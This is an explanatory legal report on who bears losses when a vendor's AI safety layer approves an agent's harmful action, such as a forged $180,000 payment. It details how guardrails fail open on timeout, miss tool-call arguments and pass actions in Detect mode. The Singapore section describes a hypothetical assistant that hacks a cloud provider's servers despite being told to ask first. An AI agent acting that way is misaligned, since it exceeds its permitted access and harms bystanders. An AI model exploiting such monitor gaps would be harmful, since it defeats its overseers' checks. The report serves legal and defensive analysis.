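# Who answers for harm when a third-party safety layer approved an AI agent's action

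## The parties and what a safety layer's approval means

An AI agent is software in which a language model plans steps and uses tools to carry them out, for example to edit files or make payments. A tool call is the agent's request to other software to perform one of these actions. A wrong tool call can do damage within seconds, so companies that run agents often add a safety layer, also called a guardrail. This software inspects the agent's inputs, outputs or tool calls and allows, flags or blocks them. Some companies build their own, while others buy one from a guardrail vendor, a company separate from both the business running the agent and the supplier of the model.

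When a third-party safety layer approves an AI agent's action and the action causes harm, four parties might have to pay. The user gave the instruction, the deployer put the agent to work and gave it permissions, the model provider supplied the language model, and the vendor supplied the safety layer. The vendor's position is the least familiar of the four and depends largely on what its approval meant.

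### The case

Suppose an accounting firm uses an agent to pay its clients' bills, and pays an outside vendor $24,000 a year for a safety layer that checks the agent's tool calls. An employee tells the agent to pay the overdue invoices, one of which is forged. The safety layer checks the tool call for that payment and returns "allow", and the agent sends $180,000 of a client's money to a fraudster.

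Here the employee is the user and the firm is the deployer. The client has a contract with the firm but none with the vendor or the model provider, so it is an outsider to both. The fraudster also owes the money, but fraudsters are usually hard to find and even harder to collect from, so people look to the other four.

In a second version, an agent in a consumer storage service deletes a person's family photographs after the same verdict. There is no thief to pursue, the victim is a consumer, and the loss is hard to value in money. This report uses both versions because the law treats the two losses differently in several places.

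### From instruction to execution

Copilot Studio, Microsoft's product for building agents, can connect to outside safety layers, and Microsoft publishes the message format. When a user gives an instruction, the model picks a tool and fills in its inputs, which for a payment would be the payee, the account and the amount. Before running the tool, the agent sends the safety layer a request with the user's message, a description of the tool and the proposed inputs. The request can also include recent chat, the outputs of earlier tools and the model's stated reason for choosing the tool. It always identifies the agent and may identify the user. After the layer replies, the agent either runs the tool or skips it.

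In Microsoft's sample of a safety check, a user asks an agent to email a customer called John Doe, and the agent proposes an email to him with a blind copy to an attacker. The sample reply that blocks this action has four fields: the decision, a numeric reason code, a sentence identifying the noncompliant address in the blind-copy line, and diagnostic data. The sample reply that allows an action has one field, "blockAction", set to false. A vendor may add reasons to an approval, but the format does not require any.

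In the accounting case, the request would contain the employee's instruction, the text of the forged invoice as the output of an earlier tool, and a payment tool with the fraudster's account among its inputs. It would probably not contain the account where the firm had previously paid the genuine supplier, unless the agent had looked it up. A careful bookkeeper would catch the forgery by comparing the two accounts.

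According to a Microsoft preview guide for administrators, the agent proceeds after an approval with no visible effect for the user. It is therefore difficult to argue that the employee using the agent relied on this particular approval, although the firm may well have relied on having the product.

### When the check does not answer in time

An action can also go ahead without any approval. Microsoft tells developers that if the agent gets no reply within 1,000 milliseconds, it behaves as if the reply had been "allow". The administrators' guide describes a setting for late replies and errors, which allows the action by default but can be changed to block it. A note in the same guide, however, says that the tool runs if no decision arrives within one second. *Microsoft Copilot Studio Collector*, the manual for a layer from the security company CrowdStrike that uses this connection, says that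 after one second Copilot Studio applies whichever behaviour the deployer configured, which supports the guide's description of a setting.

Other products start from the opposite default. Apache APISIX, an open-source gateway that routes a company's traffic to language models, can call a safety layer from the security company Lakera. If Lakera's layer doesn't respond within five seconds, the gateway blocks the request unless the deployer has turned on the "fail_open" option, according to Apache APISIX's *ai-lakera-guard*. CrowdStrike's layer fails open when a deployer connects it through NVIDIA's guardrails toolkit, so traffic continues even if the check itself fails.

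So a payment going through does not prove that a vendor approved it. The accounting case does not have this problem because the layer did answer. In a real dispute, somebody would have to use the trace, the time-ordered record of the agent's steps, to prove that it did.

The APISIX plugin also does not send the arguments of tool calls to Lakera. A firm could install the plugin, pay for Lakera's detectors, and still have an agent make a payment whose details the detectors never received.

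### What a verdict contains and who configures it

Lakera's layer, which Check Point now markets as AI Guardrails, can return a much more detailed verdict than Microsoft's single field. According to Lakera's *Guard API Endpoint*, the basic reply contains a true-or-false "flagged" field, the project's mode, and an identifier for the request. If the deployer asks for a breakdown, the reply also lists each detector that ran, whether it found something, and its confidence level.

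In an example from Lakera's *Screening Agent Conversations*, a shopper asks a retailer's support agent about an order. The agent instead proposes to export customer records, including a bank account number and a social security number, to an outside email address. The verdict is "flagged", with three detections: one for the dangerous action and one for each number. It also includes a plain-language reason and a suggestion that the agent ask the user to confirm the destination.

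The deployer makes most of the choices behind such a verdict. Its policy determines where each detector runs, so a detector might check user messages but not tool calls. The deployer also sets the threshold, the score at which the layer blocks. Lakera's *Policies* lists four levels, from L1, which produces very few false alarms, to L4, which Lakera calls "paranoid" and makes the default. Lakera warns that its default policy will probably flag too much for production use, and one rollout it suggests starts blocking at L1 and then moves to stricter levels. A deployer that stays at L1 has accepted more misses in exchange for fewer interruptions, and a court might reasonably ask who made that choice and on whose advice.

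In Detect mode, which lets a customer observe the product before relying on it, the main answer, "flagged", is false by design even when a detector has found a threat. Only the breakdown and the logs show the detection. A lawyer would need to know the mode before drawing conclusions from a reply that reads "flagged: false".

Even when a safety layer flags an action, the action may still go ahead. Lakera's *AI Guardrails Integration Guide* leaves the response to the customer's application, which may block the action, ask the user to confirm it, or only log the event. Similarly, a sample report in Palo Alto Networks' *Use Cases* classifies a shell script that downloads and runs a program as "malicious" but gives the action as "allow", because the customer's settings determine the response.

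The vendor still controls a good deal. It builds the detectors and chooses the defaults, and Check Point's engineers will, with the customer's consent, calibrate the detection models on the customer's data. Sometimes a third company is also involved. The instructions for Bifrost, a gateway that can call Check Point's service, describe Check Point as owning the policy and the detector's decision, while the gateway controls when the check runs and what happens next. But the same instructions have the customer choose the detectors and the sensitivity in Check Point's dashboard. "Owning" the policy is therefore a loose description, and each of the three companies could cite it when something goes wrong.

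### What "allow" means

In most of these products, an approval means that a search found nothing. For Lakera, an unflagged result in normal operation means that none of the configured guardrails detected a threat. Palo Alto Networks labels content "benign" by default when it detects no threat. Google Cloud's *SanitizationResult*, the reference page for the verdicts of Model Armor's filters, gives the approving value as NO_MATCH_FOUND, which means that no filter in the configuration matched. A separate field records whether all, some, or none of the filters ran.

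A safety layer's approval does not mean that an action is right or that somebody with authority approved it. For example, Lakera's *Agent Behavior Defense* includes a beta detector for tool calls, which flags a call only if two conditions hold. The action would have to leak data, escalate access or privileges, or destroy system resources, and nothing in the user's messages or the deployer's standing instructions could justify it. Text that arrives through a tool, such as the contents of an invoice, never counts as justification.

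The $180,000 payment is none of the three types, so the detector passes it without reaching the second condition. Lakera's list of permitted tools would not help either, because an agent that pays invoices needs the payment tool on the list. The detector for prompt attacks might catch a forged invoice with hidden instructions to the agent, but not an ordinary forgery with a false account number. The data-leakage detector could fire, since it recognises international bank account numbers in a tool call. But it would also fire on genuine payments to such accounts, so the firm would have good reason to turn it off for tool calls. The layer can therefore work exactly as its manual describes and still return "allow" for this payment.

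Approval to delete the photographs needs a different explanation, because deleting persistent resources is on Lakera's list. The detector may have treated a request from the owner to free up space, or the storage service's own standing instructions, as justification. The service may never have enabled the detector, or may have left the project in Detect mode. The detector may also have missed the deletion, since Lakera ships it in a conservative configuration that favours few false alarms over catching every marginal case. These explanations point to different parties, but the response is "allow" in every case.

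Vendors sometimes describe their checks more broadly. Cisco names the equivalent field "is_safe". Microsoft has written that Defender, its security product for these agents, evaluates "both the intent and destination of every action". In June 2026, Lakera's *AI Agent Security Early Access* (2026) announced a detector for tool calls "inconsistent with the user's intent", but the current manual describes the narrower test, under which an off-topic but harmless call passes. A deployer that relied on the broader language when buying can fairly complain that it expected more than a search for listed threats.

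That complaint gives the accounting firm only limited help, because the employee asked for overdue invoices to be paid and the agent paid what looked like one. Even a detector that perfectly compared the call with the user's intent would probably have let it through, since the fault was in the invoice and finding it required a fact from outside the conversation. Microsoft's claim to evaluate the destination comes closer to covering this case, but a checker can tell little from an unfamiliar account number without the supplier's payment history.

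### Compensating the victim and dividing the loss

The client wants its $180,000 back and has no particular interest in whose software failed. Whom it can make pay is a separate question from how the firm, the vendor and the model provider then share the cost. The two questions fall under different rules and often have different answers.

A client's claim outside contract is usually for negligence. A party is negligent if it owed the victim a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable person in its position would have taken, and thereby caused the loss. The firm plainly owed its client a duty of care in handling the client's money. It is much less clear whether a vendor owes a duty to a client it has never dealt with. Under strict liability, the victim does not have to prove carelessness, but must still show that the defendant's product or activity caused the harm and, under most product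 liability rules, that the product was defective.

Privity of contract is the rule that, with exceptions, only the parties to a contract can enforce it or be bound by it, so the client ordinarily cannot sue on the vendor's promises to the firm. For the same reason, a liability cap in the vendor's contract limits what the firm can recover but does not automatically limit what the client can recover. A negligence claim by the client is difficult because the client has suffered pure economic loss, which is financial loss that does not follow from injury to a person or damage to property. Courts are reluctant to compensate such loss in negligence between strangers. The owner of the photographs may have a stronger claim if the court treats deleted files as damaged property.

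When several parties are liable for the same loss, many legal systems impose joint and several liability, which lets the victim recover the whole sum from any one of them. The party that pays can then claim contribution, which means recovering the others' shares from them. If the firm repays the client in full and a court sets the vendor's share at a fifth, the vendor would owe the firm $36,000, or a year and a half of fees. The parties can also agree on a different split beforehand through an indemnity, a promise by one to cover the other's losses or liabilities.

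However, a firm can usually claim contribution only from a party that was itself liable to the victim. If the vendor was not liable to the client, the firm generally has no contribution claim against it and must rely on what the vendor promised in its contract with the firm.

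## What published contracts say about losses

If the accounting firm has repaid its client and wants the money back from the vendor, the firm's claim starts with the vendor contract. For many customers, that contract is the standard form on the vendor's website. Large customers often negotiate their own terms, which vendors seldom publish, so the standard forms show only a vendor's opening position. The vendor will rely on the contract's clauses, but a court may read them narrowly or refuse to enforce them.

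### What vendors promise about the check

Check Point, which owns Lakera, provides its cloud services "as is". Its *Terms of Service* (version 1.20, undated) cover everything it sells except its firewall and management appliances. Check Point does not warrant that a service will meet the customer's requirements or work without error. If the safety layer approves a fraudulent payment, the customer therefore has no express promise about the quality of the check to rely on.

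Check Point promises to use commercially reasonable efforts to keep its "AI Application Security" service available for 99.5% of each month. If availability falls short, the customer can claim three or ten extra days of subscription. Only minutes in which the service is "completely unavailable" count as an outage. A layer that takes two seconds to answer therefore counts as available, although an agent built in Copilot Studio stops waiting after one second and may go ahead with the action.

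Palo Alto Networks' *End User License Agreement* (2025) contains a firmer promise, that a subscription will perform materially as its published specifications describe. The company's *Legal Document Archive* lists no superseded version later than June 2022, so the February 2025 text appears to be current. To use this warranty, the firm would have to show that the approval departed from the specifications. That is difficult with a forged invoice, because a layer can work exactly as specified and still approve the payment. Palo Alto Networks also disclaims any warranty that its products will protect against all possible threats. Even if the firm proves a breach of warranty, Palo Alto Networks only has to correct the product or, failing that, refund prepaid fees for the part that did not conform.

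Amazon Web Services (AWS) both runs a platform for agents and supplies safety layers. *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (AWS, 2026) announced in June that AWS's guardrails could check the inputs of every call an agent makes to a tool through the AWS gateway. The AWS customer agreement (AWS, 2026), updated the same month, offers the company's services "as is" and makes the customer responsible for configuring them properly.

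Vendors often claim more in their advertising than they promise in their contracts. ITPro's *Check Point buys Lakera to secure the full enterprise AI lifecycle* reported detection rates above 98% for Lakera's products. At a 98% rate, about one attack in fifty still gets through. The contract contains no comparable promise, and under Check Point's terms, those terms are the entire understanding between the parties. The AWS agreement expressly supersedes earlier "representations". Clauses like these make it hard to sue over a sales claim, although many legal systems still allow suits for fraud.

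Small vendors tend to be blunter about this. SafePrompt sells detection of prompt injection (hidden instructions that hijack a model). Its *Terms of Service* (2025) tell customers that no security product is perfect and that, if an injection gets through, the company owes nothing beyond its liability cap. Sphyr sells a product that screens the web requests agents send. Its *Terms of Service & Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) compare the product to a seat belt and state that it does not evaluate the meaning or intent of a prompt or protect against prompt injection. If a firm bought Sphyr's product to catch bad payments, these terms would make it easy to prove that it had bought the wrong product.

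### How much of the $180,000 the firm could recover

A common liability cap is twelve months' fees. The firm pays its vendor $24,000 a year, so under such a cap it could recover at most $24,000 of its $180,000 loss, or about 13%. The firm would bear the other $156,000 even if the vendor were clearly at fault.

The exact wording can change that figure. AWS counts only fees paid in the twelve months before the liability arose, and only for the service at fault. A firm that pays $2,000 a month and suffers the fraud after three months would have a cap of $6,000. Check Point uses the licence fee it received for the subscription that caused the damage. If the firm had paid $72,000 in advance for three years, it could argue that the cap is the full amount. But if the firm bought through a reseller that kept a margin, Check Point could argue that it "received" less than the firm paid.

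Sphyr's cap is the fees paid in the 30 days before the claim, or about $2,000 for a customer paying monthly at the same annual rate. But Sphyr sells prepaid credits that last a year. A customer that bought credits in January and made a claim in June might have paid nothing in those 30 days, which would make the cap zero.

At the other end, Palo Alto Networks caps direct damages at $1 million or the price of the product, whichever is greater, and lifts that cap for gross negligence. The $180,000 is well under the cap. But correction or refund is the only remedy for breach of the warranty, so the firm would need some other basis, such as negligence, to recover the $180,000.

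The *Terms of Service* (2026) of SovereignShield, a small vendor, exclude liability for indirect losses from a security breach "even if the payload passed through the SovereignShield API", but oddly set no cap on direct losses. They also disclaim all warranties about how complete or reliable the filters are, so a customer would have the same problem finding a basis for a claim.

The table assumes that each vendor charges the firm $24,000 a year.

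| Vendor | Liability cap | Most the firm could recover |
|---|---|---|
| AWS | Fees for the service at fault over the previous 12 months | $24,000 |
| Check Point | Licence fee for the subscription at fault | $24,000 on a one-year licence |
| Palo Alto Networks | $1 million or the price paid, whichever is greater | $180,000, if a claim outside the warranty succeeds |
| SafePrompt | 12 months' fees or $100, whichever is greater | $24,000 |
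| Sphyr | Fees paid in the 30 days before the claim | About $2,000 if billed monthly |
| SovereignShield | None stated for direct loss | $180,000, if the loss is direct and a claim survives the disclaimer |

These are upper limits, and the firm may recover less because all six vendors also exclude indirect or consequential losses. A direct loss follows naturally from the breach, while a consequential one depends on the customer's particular circumstances. The vendor would argue that it only supplied software, and that the theft of a client's money was a consequential loss. The firm would answer that it bought the product to stop bad payments, so a bad payment is a direct loss. The firm seems to have the better argument if the vendor sold the product for checking payments, and a weaker one if the vendor sold it as a general filter for prompt attacks. If the vendor wins this point, the firm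 may recover nothing.

The storage service whose agent deleted the family photographs is in a worse position. Check Point excludes liability for "loss of or corruption of data" and makes the customer solely responsible for backups. AWS excludes liability for the value of the customer's content, and Palo Alto Networks includes lost data among the indirect losses it will not pay for. Lakera's detector for destructive tool calls is also in beta, and Check Point accepts no liability for beta features and advises customers not to rely exclusively on them. Check Point may therefore have no liability, even up to the usual cap, for the detector best suited to preventing this deletion.

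The cost of suing can also deter claims. Check Point's terms send disputes to Tel Aviv courts under Israeli law, and few accounting firms would litigate there over $24,000. SafePrompt requires arbitration in Orange County, California, and the winner may recover its legal fees from the loser.

### The client's claim and the indemnities

Check Point disclaims liability "to you or any third party", but the liability caps in vendors' contracts generally do not limit what the client can recover, because the client is not a party to those contracts (the doctrine of privity). If the client can show that the vendor owed it a duty of care, the client can claim the full $180,000 from the vendor.

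An exception applies when a company buys Check Point's service as a managed service provider, which runs the product for its own customers. Check Point then requires the provider to get each customer's consent to the terms. A customer that consented could be bound by a cap it had probably never read.

The firm may still bear the loss if the client sues the vendor instead. Under the AWS agreement, the customer indemnifies AWS against outsiders' claims about the customer's use of its services, and the liability cap does not apply to this obligation. If the client won $180,000 from AWS because a guardrail had failed, AWS could try to recover the whole sum from the firm, while the firm's own claim against AWS would be capped at $24,000. The firm would have a defence, because many American courts require very clear wording to make one party pay for another's negligence.

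Sphyr and SafePrompt also ask customers for broad indemnities, and Sphyr's extends to claims arising from the agent's own use of the service. Palo Alto Networks' agreement has no such indemnity. Check Point asks for a narrower one, covering unauthorised use, breach of the terms, and violations of law or of other people's rights. Its terms also forbid using the services "for the benefit of third parties". An accounting firm that checks payments for its clients arguably does this, and a strict vendor could call it unauthorised use. The firm should settle the point in writing when it buys the service.

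None of the vendors offers an indemnity for approving a harmful action. In these general terms, Check Point, Palo Alto Networks and AWS indemnify customers against claims that the vendors' own products infringe intellectual property, which would not include a loss from a forged invoice.

The caps also affect how the parties share a loss after one of them has paid the victim. In the earlier example, a court set the vendor's share at a fifth, or $36,000. A cap covering all theories of liability would probably reduce the firm's contribution claim to $24,000, leaving the firm to absorb the other $12,000 of the vendor's share.

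### Who has to keep the records

To enforce any of these terms, the firm must show what the layer checked and what result it returned. Check Point's *Privacy Data Sheet* (2026) lists a retention period of the subscription plus three months for data from the cloud version of Lakera's layer, including prompts, tool information, outputs and confidence scores. But the customer can delete prompts or restrict their retention, and may have done so for good privacy reasons before anyone knew of a dispute. The service also masks international bank account numbers when somebody reviews a prompt, so an investigator may need another source for the fraudster's account number. Check Point describes the sheet as for awareness only, so the retention period is weaker than a contractual promise.

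Sphyr keeps its request log for 180 days as hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from data. A hash can help confirm that a document somebody still has matches the one logged, but nobody can read the document from it. Sphyr deletes its raw diagnostic reasons after 30 days and warns customers that the service is not a compliance archive. If a fraud surfaces when the genuine supplier complains six weeks later, those reasons would already be deleted.

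SafePrompt's free version stores the text of blocked prompts for 24 hours and then keeps only hashes. SafePrompt describes no similar collection for prompts it allows. That makes sense for a company studying attacks, but it may leave a customer without the evidence needed to show a wrongful approval.

The Palo Alto Networks agreement classifies logs as "Systems Data", which the company may use to improve its products and must keep confidential. The company may not give unaffiliated third parties logs that identify the customer unless the law or a court order requires it. The agreement does not give the customer a right to a copy of the logs. Under the AWS agreement, if the client's lawyers subpoena AWS in a dispute over the firm's use of AWS services, the firm must pay for AWS employees' time at their current hourly rates and for reasonable legal fees.

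The clearest duty to keep records in these documents falls on the customer. In its separate service terms, AWS (2026) agrees to defend customers against claims that the output of certain AI services infringes intellectual property, but only if the customer has kept enough records to show that it is eligible.

A vendor may also restrict testing, which matters to a customer trying to prove that a product misses too much. Palo Alto Networks forbids customers from publishing benchmark results for its products. AWS allows publication if the customer discloses enough information for others to replicate the test.

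### Model providers and agent platforms

The firm might next pursue the model provider, but its terms are no more helpful. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on November 13, make customers responsible for actions its agentic features take on their behalf. Customers must also provide oversight suited to the task and its possible consequences. They are responsible for purchases and payments, and must monitor their accounts and promptly raise errors with the bank or payment provider.

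That section covers OpenAI's own agents. A firm that builds an agent on OpenAI's models is in a similar position under the services agreement, whose version number suggests a date of May 2025. The agreement makes the customer solely responsible for judging whether the model's output is accurate and suitable, and requires the customer to indemnify OpenAI against third-party claims related to the customer's applications. OpenAI warrants that its services will materially match their documentation, but again caps its liability at twelve months' fees, except for gross negligence, wilful misconduct and indemnities.

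If the firm pays OpenAI $10,000 a year, it can recover at most $34,000 under the two caps and still bears at least $146,000.

The employee who typed the instruction barely appears in these contracts. In a business account, the organisation is the customer and OpenAI holds it responsible for whatever its users do, so the contracts give OpenAI no obvious way to claim against the employee personally. Employment law determines whether the firm can recover its losses from the employee, and an employee who asked for overdue invoices to be paid has done nothing unusual.

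AWS's terms for its AgentCore Payments feature fit the payment case almost exactly. The feature carries messages between a customer's agents, the companies that hold the customer's digital wallets, and sellers. Under the service terms of May 11, 2026, the customer must test and monitor the feature, add suitable safeguards such as human approval, and ensure that transactions are "accurate and authorized". The customer is also "solely responsible" for any resulting transactions, disputes and payment liability. In September, ConductAtlas' *AWS Service Terms*, a page that tracks changes to the document, recorded that AWS had dropped the feature's "Preview" label, with no other substantive change.

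That clause has no exception for a payment that AWS's own guardrail approved. A customer can therefore buy the agent platform, the payment connection and the safety layer from AWS and still be solely responsible for the transaction. Hiring AWS's consultants makes little difference, because the customer remains responsible for testing and deploying whatever they recommend. A customer that complains within ninety days can have unprofessional work redone or refunded.

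### Replacing OpenAI's safety features with an outside layer

Some deployers may turn off a model provider's safety features because they already pay for a separate layer. They can then lose OpenAI's output indemnity, which covers claims that a model's output infringes someone's intellectual property. The indemnity lapses if the customer "disabled, ignored, or did not use" relevant citation, filtering or safety features that OpenAI provides.

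In the payment case the firm loses nothing by this, because the indemnity never covered stolen money. But the same agent might also write a newsletter for a client and reproduce a photographer's copyrighted text. If the firm had switched off a relevant OpenAI filter, the indemnity would no longer cover that claim. That loss is significant because OpenAI exempts this indemnity from the liability cap. The outside vendor would not cover the claim either. Check Point, for example, indemnifies customers when its own service infringes somebody's rights, but here the infringing text came from the model.

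OpenAI doesn't define which of its features are "relevant" to a claim. A filter for copied text is plainly relevant to a copyright claim, while a detector for prompt injection probably isn't. The safest course is to leave OpenAI's features on and use the outside layer in addition to them.

Even that may not be enough, because the indemnity also excludes output that somebody has modified or "used in combination with" products from outside OpenAI. A layer that masks part of an answer has modified it. Read literally, the combination wording would exclude almost every useful agent, since agents work by combining a model's output with other companies' tools. Palo Alto Networks limits its similar exclusion to claims that would not have arisen without the combination, but OpenAI's wording has no such limit. A court might well read one in, since the indemnity would otherwise give little protection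 to customers who use the product normally. Still, a deployer that wants this cover should ask OpenAI to confirm in writing that the chosen layer does not affect it.

AWS has a comparable rule. It withdraws its own output indemnity if the customer interferes with available filters or fails to enable them.

Leaving an optional feature off is different from bypassing one that OpenAI has not made optional. The services agreement forbids customers from bypassing "protective measures or safety mitigations". A customer that does so breaches the agreement and must indemnify OpenAI for resulting claims by outsiders. It also loses its protection from liability for OpenAI's indirect losses.

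### Where the law limits these terms

Businesses have some protection from harsh terms, though much less than consumers do. In England, under the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977, a supplier that limits its liability for negligence, or uses its standard terms to limit its liability, must show that the limit was reasonable. The courts consider the parties' bargaining strength, the supplier's resources and whether it could have insured the risk. In *St Albans v ICL*, faulty software led a council to overestimate its population and set its local tax too low. The trial judge refused to enforce a £100,000 cap, partly because the supplier carried £50 million of insurance. English courts are less willing to intervene when two companies of similar strength have negotiated the clause. Palo Alto Networks sells to customers outside the Americas through a British company and under English law, so the Act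 could apply to its terms.

German law also bars suppliers from using standard terms to exclude liability for gross negligence, even in contracts between businesses. When a clause goes too far, German courts generally strike out all of it rather than narrow it. However, a German customer that accepts Check Point's terms agrees to Israeli law. Israel's statute on standard contracts presumes that a supplier's exemption from liability is unfair, but the supplier can rebut this.

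In the United States, whether a contract can limit a supplier's liability depends mainly on how badly the supplier behaved. California's Civil Code bars contracts that exempt a party from responsibility for its own fraud or wilful injury. In New York, a liability cap does not protect a supplier that was grossly negligent, meaning that it acted with something close to reckless indifference to others' rights. In the leading case, *Sommer v. Federal Signal* (1992), a fire alarm monitoring company, whose role resembled that of a safety layer, failed to pass on a signal. The Court of Appeals held that neither the company's disclaimer nor its cap would protect it if it had been grossly negligent. Delta Air Lines has alleged gross negligence against CrowdStrike over a faulty software update in 2024.

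Missing the forged invoice would rarely meet that standard, because a vendor is hardly reckless for missing something it never claimed to detect in its manual. A vendor that knew a fault was turning blocks into approvals and left the service running for a week would be more likely to meet it. Ordinary carelessness, such as releasing a poorly tested detector, falls between these cases, and an American court would usually enforce the cap between two businesses.

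The owner of the photographs has stronger protection. Consumer law in the European Union and the United Kingdom lets courts disregard unfair terms in the storage service's contract with its users, and the EU's new product liability rules bar companies from contracting out of their liability to an injured person. The storage service could then owe the consumer the full amount but recover from the vendor only up to the vendor's cap.

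### What a negotiated contract can change

A customer with bargaining power can ask for a higher cap on losses from failed checks. The cap would need to be seven and a half times the annual fee to cover the $180,000 payment. The contract should also state that money sent to the wrong account is a direct loss, since a higher cap is useless if the vendor can call the loss consequential. For the same reason, it should say that correction or refund is not the only remedy.

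A useful warranty would be narrower than a promise to stop all harm. The vendor might warrant that, at an agreed threshold, the layer blocks a stated share of an agreed set of test cases, which the customer could check. For payments, the parties would also have to decide who gives the layer each supplier's payment history. The contract could require the vendor to preserve all verdicts from the day the customer reports an incident and to hand them over within a fixed time. For high-risk systems, the EU's AI Act separately requires a written agreement with component suppliers that covers information and technical access.

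Vendors have a reasonable argument for keeping their caps. A company that earns $24,000 from a customer can't see how large that customer's payments will be, and having to repay every missed fraud would in effect make it an insurer. But it knows more than anyone else about how often its product fails, and could charge for the risk. If one customer in fifty lost $180,000 each year through the vendor's fault, full compensation would cost an average of $3,600 per customer, or 15% of the fee. If one in five did, the average would be $36,000, more than the fee. Without reliable failure rates, neither side can tell which figure is closer to the actual cost.

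A negotiated promise may also have no effect if it is in the wrong document. AWS and Palo Alto Networks reject conflicting terms that a customer puts in its purchase order. Mindgard, which tests AI systems for weaknesses, lets an order form override its *Master Services Agreement* (2026) only if the form expressly says so. Cisco's *General Terms* (2025) apply independently of any contract the customer has with a Cisco partner, so a concession from a reseller may not bind Cisco.

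The customer should also keep a dated copy of the terms it accepted. AWS can change its agreement by posting a new version, and Check Point can revise its terms at any time. Check Point's terms are undated, which could make it hard to prove a year later which text applied on the day of the fraud.

### Insurance

Insurance may be a more realistic source of money than the vendor, but ordinary policies are poorly suited to these losses. General liability insurance mainly covers bodily injury and damage to tangible property. The standard American form does not count electronic data as tangible property, so it would probably cover neither the stolen money nor the photographs. Insurers have also begun to exclude AI explicitly. Verisk, which drafts standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies in January 2026. W. R. Berkley,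 a large commercial insurer, has drafted a broader exclusion, which applies to almost any use of AI, for professional and directors' liability policies.

The accounting firm's professional liability policy fits the claim most naturally, since the client is complaining about professional work, unless the policy has such an exclusion or one for stolen funds. Crime insurance may also cover payments induced by fraud, although often only up to a lower limit than the rest of the policy. Many crime policies describe an employee who was deceived into sending money. Here the employee gave an honest instruction and the software acted on the forgery, so an insurer could argue that nobody was deceived in the way the policy requires.

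A few companies now sell insurance for AI. Armilla, which works with insurers at Lloyd's of London, launched cover in 2025 for claims arising when an AI tool performs worse than expected. That could help if a detector got worse after an update, but it would be less useful for the forged invoice, where the layer may have worked as it always had. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, also launched in 2025, ties its cover for AI agents to an audit of their safeguards. A deployer should ask any such insurer whether the policy covers a payment that every safeguard approved.

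An insurer that pays the firm usually takes over the firm's claim against the vendor, and the vendor can invoke the same liability cap against the insurer.

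## How lawyers apply negligence to each party

The client has no contract with the vendor, so it will usually have to prove negligence to recover anything from the vendor. Courts have decided few negligence cases about AI agents, so lawyers have mostly reasoned from hypothetical cases and older law. Two groups of lawyers, one in Singapore and one in England, published analyses of this kind in 2026. Both wrote at length about model providers and deployers but said very little about companies that sell safety layers, so the vendor's position has to be inferred from what they wrote about other parties.

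### Singapore's hypothetical

Between March and May 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, convened more than twenty members of the country's legal community to discuss who should bear the losses that AI agents cause. IMDA's *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026) reports their views and disagreements but makes no specific policy recommendations. The participants came from government, universities, law firms and companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, but none came from a consumer organisation.

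In the group's main hypothetical, a company sells a general-purpose assistant that can operate a computer. A user, Alice, gives it access to a cloud-hosted document containing her personal and credit card details, and tells it to ask permission before any high-impact action. She later asks it to sign her up for a popular class when registration opens at midnight. The cloud service is down for maintenance at that hour, so the assistant hacks into the provider's servers to get the document. The break-in prolongs the outage and exposes other customers' files, and some of those customers lose money to identity thieves. In its recorded reasoning, the assistant classed the hack as high-impact but noted that Alice was asleep and the class might soon be full.

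The group listed what each party controlled and what a reasonable party might have done with that control. The table gives the main entries and matches each party to the nearest one in the accounting firm's case.

| Party in the hypothetical | What it controls | What reasonable care might include | Nearest party in the payment case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Training, safety tests, built-in guardrails | Training the model to follow instructions, guarding against illegal acts, disclosing known weaknesses | Model provider |
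| Tooling provider | The code that carries out clicks and other actions | A tool that works, and perhaps a block on websites known to be harmful | Supplier of the payment tool |
| Company selling the assistant | Standing instructions, choice of tools, added guardrails, approval features | Testing for unsafe actions, providing human oversight, disclosing remaining risks | The firm, if it built the agent |
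| Alice | Her prompts, monitoring and approvals | Telling the agent to ask first, and some monitoring | The employee |
| Cloud provider | Little beyond its own systems | Ordinary security, and perhaps measures against agents | None |

An annex divides the supply chain more finely, into nine kinds of actor, none of which is a guardrail vendor. It mentions guardrails only as something controlled by other actors, such as the model developer, the company that builds the agent, or the deployer.

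The listed party closest to a guardrail vendor is probably the tooling provider, which also supplies a component that other companies build into an agent. In Alice's case, the group assumed that the browser tool had worked, so it only asked whether the tool's provider should have added safeguards. That reasoning fits a guardrail vendor badly because safeguards are all it sells. If its safety layer approves a harmful click, the product itself may have failed, even though the browser tool worked correctly by clicking where the agent directed it.

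### English law and Herbosch's limited repair

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* covers harm that nobody intended. The taskforce, chaired by the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, published the final version on 7 July 2026. The statement isn't law, but according to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?*, English judges have adopted the taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and smart contracts. The taskforce concluded that England needs no special regime for AI. Contracts will usually divide losses within the supply chain, and negligence will deal with most of what contracts leave open.

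The taskforce thought it "highly likely" that a developer or deployer would be liable for harm from an AI acting autonomously, "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable". Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) adds that much will depend on the system's capabilities, its autonomy, and the supervision it had or should have had.

The taskforce thought that developers of general-purpose models would seldom be liable for unforeseeable or poorly tested uses. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* explains that the maker of a narrow product, such as a tool for reading medical scans, is more exposed. It may owe patients a duty of care if it knew, or should have known, that the tool was likely to make harmful errors that radiologists would struggle to notice. A safety layer is also a narrow product whose errors are hard for its users to see, so its vendor is more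 like the scan tool's maker than like the model provider. The taskforce also thought a developer was more likely to have assumed a duty if it had released updates to address risks, as a vendor of threat detectors would be expected to do. Whether any such duty covers a stranger's purely financial loss depends on how courts have treated other kinds of checker.

In *Liability for AI Agents* (2025), Maarten Herbosch, a law professor at KU Leuven, uses economics to reach a similar conclusion about American law. Herbosch argues that lawyers exaggerate how far AI upsets the law of negligence. Judges already have rules for uncertain causes in medical cases, for instance, where nobody can be sure that a patient would have recovered with better treatment. Herbosch suggests extending some of these rules to AI, and treating good record-keeping as part of a developer's or deployer's duty.

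His programme is broader than the phrase "limited repair" implies. He would make developers strictly liable for most harm from their agents, except where a deployer made an informed choice to take the risk or where society gets much of the benefit. Deployers would still be judged under negligence, and the more they knew about the agent's limits, the higher their standard of care would be. An accounting firm with a detailed manual for its safety layer would therefore face a fairly strict standard.

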